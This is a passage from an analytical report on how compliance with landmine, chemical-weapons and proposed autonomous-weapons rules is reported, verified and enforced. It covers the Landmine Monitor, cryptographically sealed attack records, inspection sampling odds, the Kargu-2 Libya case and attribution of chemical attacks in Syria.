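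Article 7 reports seem to have influenced some behaviour. The 24 states that still keep more than 1,000 mines each for training first declared a total of about 183,000, and their latest declarations total about 97,000. They used up some of the mines in training and destroyed about 19,000 as surplus. These figures leave out states that cut their holdings below 1,000 or to nothing, so the overall fall is larger. The treaty already requires states to keep no more than the minimum, but the reports gave campaigners a number to cite to governments that kept too many.

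Publicity was less effective when compliance was expensive or the state was at war. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpiled mines and still listed 261,347 in its report for 2024. Ukraine missed its deadline in 2010. It has declared the same 3,364,433 mines every year since 2020 and has told the other parties that it cannot take an inventory until Russian forces leave.

### Campaigners who check governments

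The campaign has published the Landmine Monitor every year since 1999. Its researchers, who have no official powers under the treaty, compare governments' reports with press coverage, hospital and police data, information from mine-clearance teams and, increasingly, soldiers' online posts.

According to the 2025 edition, Ukraine told the other parties that it complied with the treaty and was investigating possible use by its forces. The researchers found videos and posts from Ukrainian units that appeared to show drones dropping anti-personnel mines, some of them homemade, and posts showing American artillery shells that scatter such mines. Ukraine acquired the American mines in November 2024, but its declared stockpile for that year includes only two Soviet-era types. The researchers could not verify where the drones had dropped the mines, and they judged the scale of Ukraine's use unclear.

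Physical evidence made it easier to build the case against Russia. Russian forces have used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine since 2022, including the POM-3, which Ukraine has never owned. A canister found with some POM-3s had a 2021 production mark.

The Monitor's newest edition, published in November 2026, records 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). At least 1,955 died, according to *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. Civilians made up about 84% of the casualties. Myanmar had the most casualties for the third year running, with 1,891, followed by Syria with 1,602, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (2026), a reprinted Al Jazeera story. The same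 story says the Monitor found that Ukraine had been using mines, a firmer finding than a year earlier. By then Ukraine had announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension, and five of Russia's neighbours had left it.

Campaigners' figures are minimums and are sometimes lower than official ones. Nigeria's government reported 577 mine casualties for 2025, while Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor had confirmed only 296 (*Preliminary Global Casualty Data*, 2026). Armed groups laid most of the mines in Nigeria, so its government probably had little reason to undercount the casualties. Officials have more reason to do so when their own forces caused the harm, as with the American strikes.

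The Monitor has exposed a great deal that governments left out. Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, has kept laying mines despite years of unflattering reports, and Ukraine has used mines more openly instead of stopping. Exposure probably has more effect on governments that want a good reputation and are not fighting for survival.

### Reports on autonomous weapons

The 2026 expert text covers responsibility and accountability, and the Convention's parties agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to a machine. But a state can hold its own officers to account without telling the public or other states. Additional Protocol I obliges commanders to report breaches to their own authorities, and an army that investigates a stray munition would normally send its findings up the same chain of command. Because the expert text is not binding, each state would decide whether to publish its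 findings.

The United States Congress requires more reporting than this from the Pentagon. Besides the notice of waivers described earlier, a law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes its directive on autonomy in weapons. A law passed in 2024 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed, including those that received a waiver. The committees can question officials under oath and withhold money, powers that readers of Article 7 reports do not have.

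Even so, the congressional committees mostly learn about approvals. Some weapons, such as ship-defence guns, are exempt from senior approval, so the list probably omits many of the weapons in daily use. The list also would not show how long a munition searched or what it hit. The public may learn even less, because the laws require reports to Congress but do not require their publication.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest that it may be too early for arms control on military AI, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without agreed limits. They cite a 2020 proposal by Michael Horowitz and colleagues for leading AI countries to be more open about their military research, and a 2024 paper by Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues that calls for more transparency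 about autonomous weapons that states are planning or have deployed. CNA wants weapons to record whether a person or the software made each decision to attack, because otherwise there would be no record of the use of autonomy.

These proposals have different purposes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want transparency alongside a ban on weapons that act without people. CNA recommends transparency partly because it could preserve the armed forces' freedom of action, as CNA thinks it did with drones. The same annual report could serve either purpose, so a drafter who wants limits should write them into the same instrument as the reporting duty. Otherwise, a state that has published its figures may argue that it has done enough.

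More than 50 states have endorsed the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It commits them to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, a phrase vague enough that a government can satisfy it with a press release.

A stronger duty would divide the information among three audiences:

- The public would get yearly totals of launches and strikes by type of weapon and region, and a date and place for each known case of civilian harm, after a delay of perhaps six months.
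- A parliamentary committee or inspector would get the limits that commanders set, the software versions they used and the known errors, in confidence.
- Another state would get prompt private notice when a weapon hit its ships, aircraft or citizens by mistake. The Soviet and American navies had a channel of this kind under their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and met every year to go through the cases.

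The American drone count lacked dates and places. These would let a hospital or a journalist match an official entry to a particular attack, or notice that an attack was missing. Listing every strike would be unrealistic in a large war. If Ukraine launched the million AI-guided drones its forces reportedly wanted for 2025, it would launch about 2,700 a day. States would have to report most strikes as totals and list individually only those in which civilians died.

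The totals would also need a clear rule on what counts. Ukraine holds that a human must make any decision to strike, so it could report no autonomous attacks while software guided thousands of its drones through their last few hundred metres. Forces should separately report attacks in which a person chose the target and software guided the drone to it. An army that recorded 50,000 such attacks one year and none the next, while using the same drones, would need to explain the change.

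Outsiders could check some of what states report fairly well. Reporters and relatives can usually establish that a munition killed people in a town, and the campaigners' work on mines shows how much outsiders can learn without official access. But they could seldom establish that the munition had searched for two hours when the order allowed 20 minutes, or that software chose the target when the report attributes the choice to a pilot. Over open sea or between trench lines, there may be no civilian witnesses.

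## Checking compliance when the difference lies in software

Two drones can have the same airframe, camera, processor and warhead but different software. One waits for a pilot to mark a target, while the other marks targets itself. Under a rule that a person must choose every target, only the first drone's attacks are lawful. A witness on the ground would see the same drone, dive and explosion in either case.

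The same drone may need a person's approval to attack one day and not the next. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) warned that converting a weapon that already finds and tracks targets into one that attacks without a person "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Gubrud and Altmann wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want such weapons banned.

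To check whether a rule on use was followed, an outsider may need to know what the installed software can do, which mode the crew had switched on, and what limits the commander had set on area, time and strikes. Evidence of one of these seldom establishes the others. For example, inspectors who examine a captured drone may learn that its software could choose targets, but not whether it did so in a given attack.

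### What inspectors could count under START

The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited things that inspectors could count. Each side could check the warheads on the other's missiles up to ten times a year. Inspectors named a base at short notice, the hosts stopped moving missiles out of it, and the inspectors picked a missile. The hosts opened its front section so the inspectors could count the warheads, which were usually covered to hide their design. Satellites watched the silos and submarines, and American monitors stood at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia.

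The hosts could have added warheads after the inspectors left, but only missile by missile over months, and another inspection might have caught them halfway. New START, the last treaty of this kind, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Wan and colleagues note, so even these weapons are no longer inspected.

Inspectors have nothing to count when a limit applies to software, and an army can change the software of a whole fleet overnight. Software is also harder to inspect without exposing secrets. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses to it. Under START, covers hid the design of warheads but let inspectors count them. Nobody has yet built a dependable equivalent for targeting code, although Lamberth and Scharre think future tools might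 confirm how a program behaves without revealing its contents.

### Inspecting the code

Inspectors could try to read the software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject this as far too intrusive, and points out that the owner could upload a different version soon after a clean inspection. Code can also be very hard to read even when it is well documented. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that a state could obscure or encrypt it.

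Lamberth and Scharre discuss two ways to deal with later changes. One is for inspectors to install a device on each weapon that alerts them whenever the weapon's software changes. This would catch an update installed after they left, unless the owner disabled the device or swapped the computer behind it. It would also raise false alarms. If a state improved its software for legitimate reasons just before a conflict, the devices would send thousands of alerts, and its rivals might conclude that it had abandoned the rule.

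The other option is to fix the permitted code in hardware, such as memory that nobody can rewrite. Lamberth and Scharre draw on *AI Verification*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, for this idea. To change the code, the owner would have to replace a part in every drone, which is slower than sending out a file and leaves something for inspectors to find. But mistakes would also be slower to correct. If a munition's seeker confused a new harbour radar with a military one, the fault would remain until someone replaced the part.

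### Sealing a record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann accept that nobody can prove in advance that a weapon cannot attack by itself, so they propose checking afterwards whether a person controlled each attack. Their method relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct a long recording from its code. A state can therefore hand over the code for a recording of an attack immediately and the recording itself much later, and anyone can then check that the two match.

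With the refinements in Altmann's article, the scheme works as follows.

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator orders the attack, a device at the station calculates a hash of the record and stamps it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
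3. The station sends the code to the weapon, where a second glass box stores it along with the time at which the weapon fired.
4. An international organisation collects the codes during inspections or over a secure link, while the recordings stay with the state.
5. Months later, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation requests those of particular attacks, recalculates the codes and compares them. It picks the attacks at random or because something about them looked suspicious.

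The scheme would detect whether a state had edited a recording after journalists began asking about a strike. It would also detect an attack in which the weapon had no contact with its operator, because the station's code would be missing from the weapon's box. If the station's time stamp were later than the weapon's, the order could not have caused the shot.

However, a matching code shows only that nobody has changed the record since the device sealed it. A unit could film an operator pressing buttons while software chose the targets, and the device would still seal the false record. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. The unit would at least have to stage the scene during each forbidden attack, with video and time stamps that fit the weapon's own data. A simpler way to cheat is to use weapons without a glass box. Altmann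 writes that the possibilities for cheating still need systematic study and that engineers have yet to develop and test the scheme.

Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the database of codes would get only "strings of gibberish". This is true of hashed video, but the thief could read the time stamps and learn how often each unit attacks. Short records are also easy to guess. If a commander's order specifies one of 1,000 areas, 100 durations, 50 target types and ten strike limits, there are 50 million possible orders. An ordinary computer could hash them all in about a minute and find the match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it would prevent such guessing.

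A glass box would not survive on a drone that explodes on impact, so in Altmann's version the drone sends its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station calculates both codes. This fails when jamming has cut the link, which is when terminal guidance matters. The station could still seal the last image the pilot saw and the pilot's click on a target. That would be enough to check a rule that the pilot must choose the target, but it would not show whether the drone hit that target.

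Sealing could also protect limits that a commander sets before launch, a use Gubrud and Altmann did not have in mind. For the munition on the coast, the launch unit would seal the order together with the software version. If a fisherman later found the wreckage 40 kilometres outside the area, or a radar operator filmed the munition still searching after its time limit, the state could not rewrite the order to match what the munition had done.

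Altmann thinks that the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, and that the main obstacle is political will. This is plausible for large drones with proper ground stations, but less so for a pilot in a trench with goggles and a handheld controller, who would need to carry another device and keep it charged and dry.

### Opening twenty records

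The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many records the inspectors open and who picks them. Suppose that 5% of a force's recorded attacks broke the rule and that inspectors open 20 records at random. Each record has a 95% chance of being clean, so all 20 are clean with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The inspectors therefore find at least one breach with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If 5% of attacks broke the rules, a random sample of 59 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one breach. The total number of attacks hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 59 records would work almost equally well for 2,000 attacks or 200,000. Detecting rarer breaches would take many more records.

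| Share of attacks that broke the rule | 20 records opened | 59 records opened | 300 records opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every breach they see. If careful staging fooled them half the time, the 64% would fall to about 40%.

The calculation fails if the owner chooses which records the inspectors see. A force with 1,000 attacks and 50 breaches has 950 clean records, so the inspectors could open 20 or 200 and find no breach. Leaving attacks out of the records has nearly the same effect. If the force never records 45 of the 50 breaches, only five remain among 955 records, and a random sample of 20 has about a 10% chance of including at least one. If it leaves out all 50, the inspectors could read every record and find no breach.

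An audit therefore needs a list of attacks that the owner did not write. The other side could supply one from its own video, wreckage and casualty reports. If it documented 200 strikes and the inspectors found no sealed record for 30 of them, up to 15% of the owner's attacks might be missing from the archive. Some of the 30 might be accidents or strikes by someone else, but the owner would have to explain them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the checking of AI data centres into confirming that declared uses are true and showing that there are no undeclared ones. For weapons in a war, looking for undeclared uses is much harder than checking declared ones.

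Records would be most useful for checking rules on human judgement. A sealed record shows when a proposal appeared, when the supervisor approved it and which images the supervisor looked at. Without access to the targeting code, inspectors could see that one person had approved 15 targets in five minutes, or had never opened the recent picture that the rule required.

### Examining downed drones

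Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that armies that use many drones also lose many. Investigators can recover flight logs, images and video from the wreckage, trace the parts, and work out how the hardware and software fit together. Kallenborn argues that the lack of any means of receiving commands is strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously, and that the lack of a chip designed for AI is strong evidence that it could not have. The argument about AI chips works for drones that recognise objects by camera, but not for older weapons such as the Harpy and the CAPTOR mine, which picked their targets without one.

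Many modern drones have both a receiver and an AI chip. The V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukraine's military intelligence described in June 2025, contains a small computing module from the American company Nvidia. It also has a mobile-internet router, with a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company, that lets a pilot fly it by video. Ukrainian intelligence says that the drone can search for and select targets itself, according to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The parts are equally consistent with that claim and with a pilot choosing every target.

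In May 2025 seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk, in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has examined recovered V2Us, said that they had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. The Long War Journal suggests that, if the targets were civilian and software chose them, the software may have failed to tell civilians from soldiers, or its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets. Investigators would need the drones' memory to determine which happened, or whether a pilot was watching, because broken airframes cannot show either.

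Owners can make that memory useless by encrypting it or destroying it on impact. Russian forces captured and took apart a Hornet, an American-made strike drone that Ukraine uses against supply roads, but did not get the software it depends on, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. Recovered drones are also a biased sample, since those that work as intended blow up. Ukrainian soldiers could study one Russian drone with automatic final guidance because jamming brought it down before it had locked on to a target, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*. An owner could also get around Kallenborn's receiver test by fitting a cheap radio that nobody uses.

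The enemy usually finds the wreckage and has a motive to plant or misdescribe evidence. Nearly everything public about the V2U comes from Ukrainian sources. An inquiry that both sides accepted would reduce this problem, but one is rarely possible.

The V2U also weakens Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 argument that a powerful autonomous weapon would need development and testing on a scale that a state could hardly hide. In a long war, testing can look like ordinary fighting. Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day and training the software as it did so.

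### Signs that others can see

An enemy can watch how a drone behaves without recovering it. Several signs suggest that nobody was choosing the targets, but each has another possible explanation.

| Sign | Other explanation |
|---|---|
| No radio signal between the drone and an operator | The pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable, or hides the signal |
| The drone hits its target under heavy jamming | The pilot chose the target before the link failed |
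| The drone reacts faster than a person could | The pilot marked the target earlier and software only timed the attack |
| More attacks at once than the force has operators | The drones flew to fixed coordinates, or each operator marked several targets |

Failing to detect a control signal is weak evidence that a drone was operating autonomously. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian military blogger who says the Hornet's control signal travels among civilian wifi traffic, and bloggers admit that Russian detectors do not cover its frequencies. A Russian soldier could therefore sincerely but wrongly report that the drone had no link. Jamming is no better a test, because some drones can still hit a target that the pilot chose before the link was lost. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* describes one such drone, the Bumblebee.

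An enemy can look for signs of a breach by comparing the number of attacks with the number of operators. If 300 drones hit 300 moving vehicles within a minute and each drone had to be steered by its own pilot, the force would have needed 300 pilots. If a pilot only had to click on a vehicle and could do so every ten seconds, 50 would have been enough. An enemy who knew that the unit had ten control stations could reasonably suspect a breach in either case. Altmann suggests using signs like this, or a swarm splitting into more independent groups than the available operators could plausibly control, to decide which sealed records to open.

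A cheat can hide these signs by adding a delay before each attack or spreading the attacks over ten minutes. Either method reduces the speed and mass that made autonomy attractive, so watching for the signs would limit a breach even if it never proved one.

### Limits on size, payload and range

Drafters can avoid the software question by limiting something physical. Gubrud and Altmann note that a ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be easy to check, because inspectors can see whether a vehicle has bomb bays, guns or room for a crew. By 2024 Altmann thought it was too late for such a ban, since around 40 countries owned armed drones and would not soon give them up.

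Lamberth and Scharre describe a narrower version, aimed at swarms of small drones that attack people, in which states would ban all small armed drones, however simple or advanced. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, because it was harder to check whether each missile carried a nuclear warhead. But such a ban would take away the pilot-flown drones that Ukraine's defence depends on, to prevent a use that Ukraine officially rejects.

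A limit on endurance would require less of states. A munition whose battery lasts 25 minutes cannot search for two hours, whatever its software, and an enemy who captures one can measure the battery. The owner could fit a larger battery when war began, but it would add weight and the enemy would find it in the wreckage. The weapon also uses its battery to fly to the search area, so the limit would shorten its range. The limit would not stop a drone from landing beside a road and waiting there. The dispute over cruise missiles under the INF treaty showed that range is hard to judge from tests alone, so the limit should apply to the capacity of the battery or fuel tank.

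Behaviour can also be easier to check than code. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how uncrewed warships act near other ships, under which each navy could write whatever software it liked as long as its ships kept their distance. A ban on all loitering munition strikes inside towns would work the same way on land, because the location of the damage would reveal a breach. Forces that keep a pilot in charge could reasonably object that the ban treats them like forces that don't. A ban only on strikes without a pilot in charge would be fairer, but others couldn't check compliance, so the drafter has to decide which matters more.

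### Why methods for data centres do not reach drones

Researchers who study agreements on advanced AI have proposed more ambitious technical checks. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a small security processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case and produces trustworthy statements about what the chip has done. They suggest states might use such chips to prove that their drones require a person's approval. One version would only report the chip's activity, and the owner could stop the reports at any time. A stricter version would block forbidden software.

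The stricter chip, if it worked, would catch the overnight update that turns 10,000 piloted drones into autonomous weapons, but Aarne and Petrie call the idea "still quite speculative". They don't know how to turn a rule of war into a test that a chip can apply, or how to stop an army from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war begins. The swap looks easy on present evidence, since the Nvidia module in Russia's V2U is smaller than a playing card and got there despite Western sanctions and export controls.

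States would also need to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one finished device in a thousand. By the same formula as in the audit, inspectors would have a 63% chance of taking apart at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 2% chance if there were 20.

Baker and colleagues list six separate ways to check large AI projects: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, meters for power and other physical signals, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They designed these for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Such a project fills buildings, draws a lot of electricity and needs a large staff, so it is hard to hide. A model that recognises vehicles can be small enough to train on a few chips in an ordinary office, and it runs inside a drone with no cable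 to tap. The meters would not detect the training either, because a run that small falls within their margin of error. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

Whistleblowers and interviews carry over to weapons better than the technical methods do. An army that installs autonomous targeting on thousands of drones has to tell the technicians who load it and the pilots who fly with it, and some of them may talk, especially after the war. But a dictatorship at war can frighten most of them into silence, and in any army many would see nothing wrong with software that kept them alive.

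### What the Kargu-2 report could show

The best-known accusation that an autonomous weapon attacked people concerns Libya. In March 2020, forces of the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli attacked the troops of Khalifa Haftar, who had besieged the city. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya covered the episode in a short passage of its final report, which was more than 500 pages long and accompanied its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). Few people noticed the passage until late May, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an article about it.

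The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) quotes the sentence, which attributes the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or" to lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that dives and explodes. Because of the "or", remotely piloted aircraft could have made every attack. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* quotes the panel's further statement that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". This describes how the weapons were set up but does not identify an occasion on which one of them picked a target.

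The evidence behind the passage was thin. A footnote credited the claim to a single confidential source, according to Aviation Week's *UN*. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reported that investigators had wreckage from a Kargu-2 but that it was unclear who had launched it. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that it was also unclear whether the drones had killed anyone.

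The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya (Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*). Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that the drones had flown to the target area by themselves and that operators on the ground had then decided on the strikes. The sources had an obvious interest in saying so. But the Kargu-2 has both a manual and an autonomous mode, so the wreckage is consistent with both their account and the panel's.

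A sealed record, the drone's memory, or intercepted signals showing whether an operator was connected could have settled the matter. A missing record could at least have counted against whoever launched the drone. No such evidence has become public.

The wreckage would have been much more useful for checking compliance with other rules. A UN embargo barred sending weapons to Libya, and it applied however the drone had found its target. Under the 2026 expert text, a system counts as autonomous if it is "capable" of attacking by itself, so the manufacturer's description of the autonomous mode would be strong evidence that the Kargu-2 is covered. Investigators would face the same problem as the panel only under a rule that depended on whether a person or the software chose the target in a particular attack.

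### Whether partial checks deter

The American National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", though it also proposed research to change that. This view has good grounds, because a state can install forbidden software on the first day of a war and not be audited until months later, when the war may already be over. A state that relied on weak checks might also restrain itself while its enemy did not.

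Gubrud replies that the prospect of exposure should be enough to deter breaches. Roughly, a breach is worth the risk if the gain is greater than the probability of detection times the loss from being caught. With a 64% chance of detection, the loss has to be a little over one and a half times the gain to deter a breach. If the force leaves most forbidden attacks unrecorded, the chance falls to 10% and the loss has to be ten times the gain. Repeated audits help, because three rounds of 20 records have about a 95% chance of catching a breach if breaches stay at 5% of the records. But if nobody punishes the breach, the loss is close to nothing and detection doesn't deter.

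The German and American navies openly broke the submarine rule once they thought they needed to, so Gubrud goes too far in concluding that no member state would find cheating worth the risk. States do respect some bans without any checks, as Gubrud and Altmann point out, but these cover weapons that few armies wanted, such as blinding lasers. Kallenborn makes the more defensible claim that checks after the event may deter the worst autonomous attacks but will not stop all of them.

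How much checking a rule needs depends on what an honest state would lose if its enemy cheated. START needed intrusive inspections because a few hundred hidden nuclear missiles might have decided a war. If one navy secretly lets its munitions search near fishing villages, it endangers the fishermen but hardly harms the other navy, which can go on obeying the limit while investigators collect evidence. A requirement that a pilot choose each target is different, because under heavy jamming the side that cheats may win the battle. Armies facing such an enemy would want proof within days, which none of these methods can provide.

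## Investigating and answering a breach

A government that suspects a breach usually begins by asking the other side to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the government can seek an inquiry into what happened and who was responsible. It can then retaliate, impose sanctions, prosecute people or cut off supplies. Armies at war seldom wait for these steps. Morrow found that one side's first violation usually brings one from the other within days, which is faster than any international inquiry works.

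### A complaint about mines

Under Article 8 of the Mine Ban Treaty, a party that doubts another's compliance sends its questions through the UN Secretary-General, and the other party has 28 days to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the complaint can go to the next meeting of the parties. A majority there can send up to nine experts to the country for up to 14 days, with 72 hours' notice. The parties can then recommend remedies, but the treaty sets no penalties for a party in breach.

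Nobody used this procedure for 26 years. On 24 July 2025, as fighting broke out on its border with Cambodia, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines and asked it for clarification, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In August it sent evidence on four incidents. Cambodia said the mines were left over from earlier wars. The Thai foreign minister complained that this did not answer Thailand's questions about particular incidents, according to The Nation Thailand's *Sihasak slams Cambodia, saying its explanations are unacceptable over newly planted landmines*. The Delegation of Cambodia replied that it had sent the Secretary-General technical details and precise locations, and accused Thailand of politicising the procedure.

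At the parties' meeting on 4 December 2025, the Delegation of Thailand (2025) pointed out that Article 8 had no precedent. The next day Thailand asked the Secretary-General to help set up an independent fact-finding mission. Thai PBS World had reported that the mission would be the treaty's first. Fighting resumed within days. Mine Action Review's *Thailand* reports that by February 2026 Thailand blamed new mines for injuries to 13 of its soldiers, while Cambodia still denied laying any. No mission appears to have reached the border by then.

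Experts on site could probably have told newly laid mines from ones that had been in the ground for decades, but they did not get there because each step of the procedure had to wait for a written answer or a yearly meeting. The treaty's compliance committee met each government separately, but Cambodia was one of its five members (Committee on Cooperative Compliance, 2025). A complaint that a loitering munition had searched outside its permitted area could stall in the same way, and there would be less physical evidence to settle it later.

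### Inspections that nobody has requested

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids making and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, has a much stronger procedure. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory, and the other party cannot refuse. The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours.

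No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since the treaty came into force in 1997. A government that asked for one would have to reveal some of its intelligence. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the accused state had moved the evidence, that state could claim that they had cleared it. It might also demand an inspection in return. Several governments accused Syria for years of hiding part of its stockpile but never requested a challenge inspection.

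The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, although nobody can measure that. For a rule on autonomous weapons, routine audits of randomly chosen records would be more useful, because no government would have to make an accusation to start them.

### Attributing chemical attacks in Syria

The best-documented investigation of a state's use of a forbidden weapon took place in Syria. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. UN inspectors were already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations. Within four weeks they confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker.

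The United States threatened to bomb Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, then negotiated a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In resolution 2118, the UN Security Council decided to impose measures if Syria did not comply or if anyone used chemical weapons there again. Attacks continued, many of them with chlorine, which has ordinary industrial uses, so Syria could keep it.

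Four bodies investigated in turn, with different powers.

| Body | Active | Could it name the attacker? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's mission | 2013 | No | Confirmed sarin in Ghouta |
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | From 2014 | No | Established whether attacks had taken place |
| Joint UN–OPCW mechanism | 2015–2017 | Yes | Four attacks by the government, two by Islamic State |
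| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team | From 2019 | Yes | Six attacks by the government, one by Islamic State |

The joint mechanism's most important case was Khan Shaykhun, where sarin killed more than 80 people on 4 April 2017. Its chemists found impurities in the samples that matched the ingredients in Syria's old stockpile, which tied the gas to the government without a witness to the order. Russia rejected the finding and vetoed three resolutions in October and November 2017 that would have kept the mechanism going, and it closed in November. Earlier that year Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over its previous findings, so the Council never imposed the measures it had promised in 2013.

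In June 2018 the OPCW's members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to give their own staff the power to identify attackers in Syria. The investigation team's first report, in 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It named the brigade, the types of bomb and the air bases, according to Arab News' *Syrian air force behind chemical attacks, investigation team finds*. The Times of Israel reported that the team's coordinator reasoned that such strategic attacks needed orders from the higher command. Syria denied the accusations and dismissed a later finding as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

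The team's fifth report, published in January (OPCW, 2026), shows how much work it can take to investigate one attack. On 1 October 2016 a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine near a hospital in caves at Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more. The Fact-Finding Mission did not conclude until January 2022 that an attack had taken place or was likely to have taken place. The attribution team then collected 53 witness statements, data on 13 samples and more than 15,600 files. It examined the cylinder, which the OPCW had kept since 2017, and tested its corrosion, paint and brass valve, partly to find out whether someone had staged the scene. It concluded that a Syrian helicopter had flown from Hama air base under the control of an elite unit, the Tiger Forces.

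The team works to a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than the proof a criminal court needs. It cannot compel anyone to give evidence, convict anyone or formally rule that a state broke the treaty. Syria first cooperated with it after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, more than eight years after the attack.

Much of this method would help investigators trace who launched a drone that hit a market, but not establish whether a person had chosen the market. Chlorine leaves marks on metal that chemists can detect years later, whereas algorithms leave few physical traces, as Lena Trabucco observes for the Hoover Institution. Attribution in Syria was also easier because the rebels had no helicopters. In Ukraine, both armies fly similar small drones, often with the same commercial parts.

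### What sanctions and strikes achieved

The threat of force in 2013 produced the clearest result, the removal of Syria's declared stockpile. In April 2017, three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it believed the attack had come from. Chlorine attacks followed, including one on Saraqib in February 2018 and one that killed 43 people in Douma that April. American, British and French forces then struck three sites linked to the chemical weapons programme.

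Investigators have not attributed any attack after Douma to the Syrian government, although the United States accused it of one in May 2019. The second set of strikes may have deterred further attacks, but the government had also retaken most of the rebel areas near Damascus by then and had less reason to use gas. The timing fits both explanations equally well.

Sanctions achieved less. The United States blacklisted 271 employees of the Syrian research centre behind the weapons in 2017, and the European Union sanctioned officers and scientists. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote, a penalty they had never used before. None of this persuaded Assad's government to cooperate. French judges issued a warrant for Assad over the 2013 attack, but Russia has given him refuge.

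The investigators' files went to a UN body that prepares criminal cases, and Syria's new government has pledged to dismantle what remains of its chemical weapons programme, according to Ahram Online's *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack*. An inquiry that cannot stop an attack may still help to convict someone after a change of government. The prospect of conviction is a weak deterrent for leaders who expect to stay in power, but an officer deciding whether to carry out an order may think further ahead.

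### The navies' yearly review

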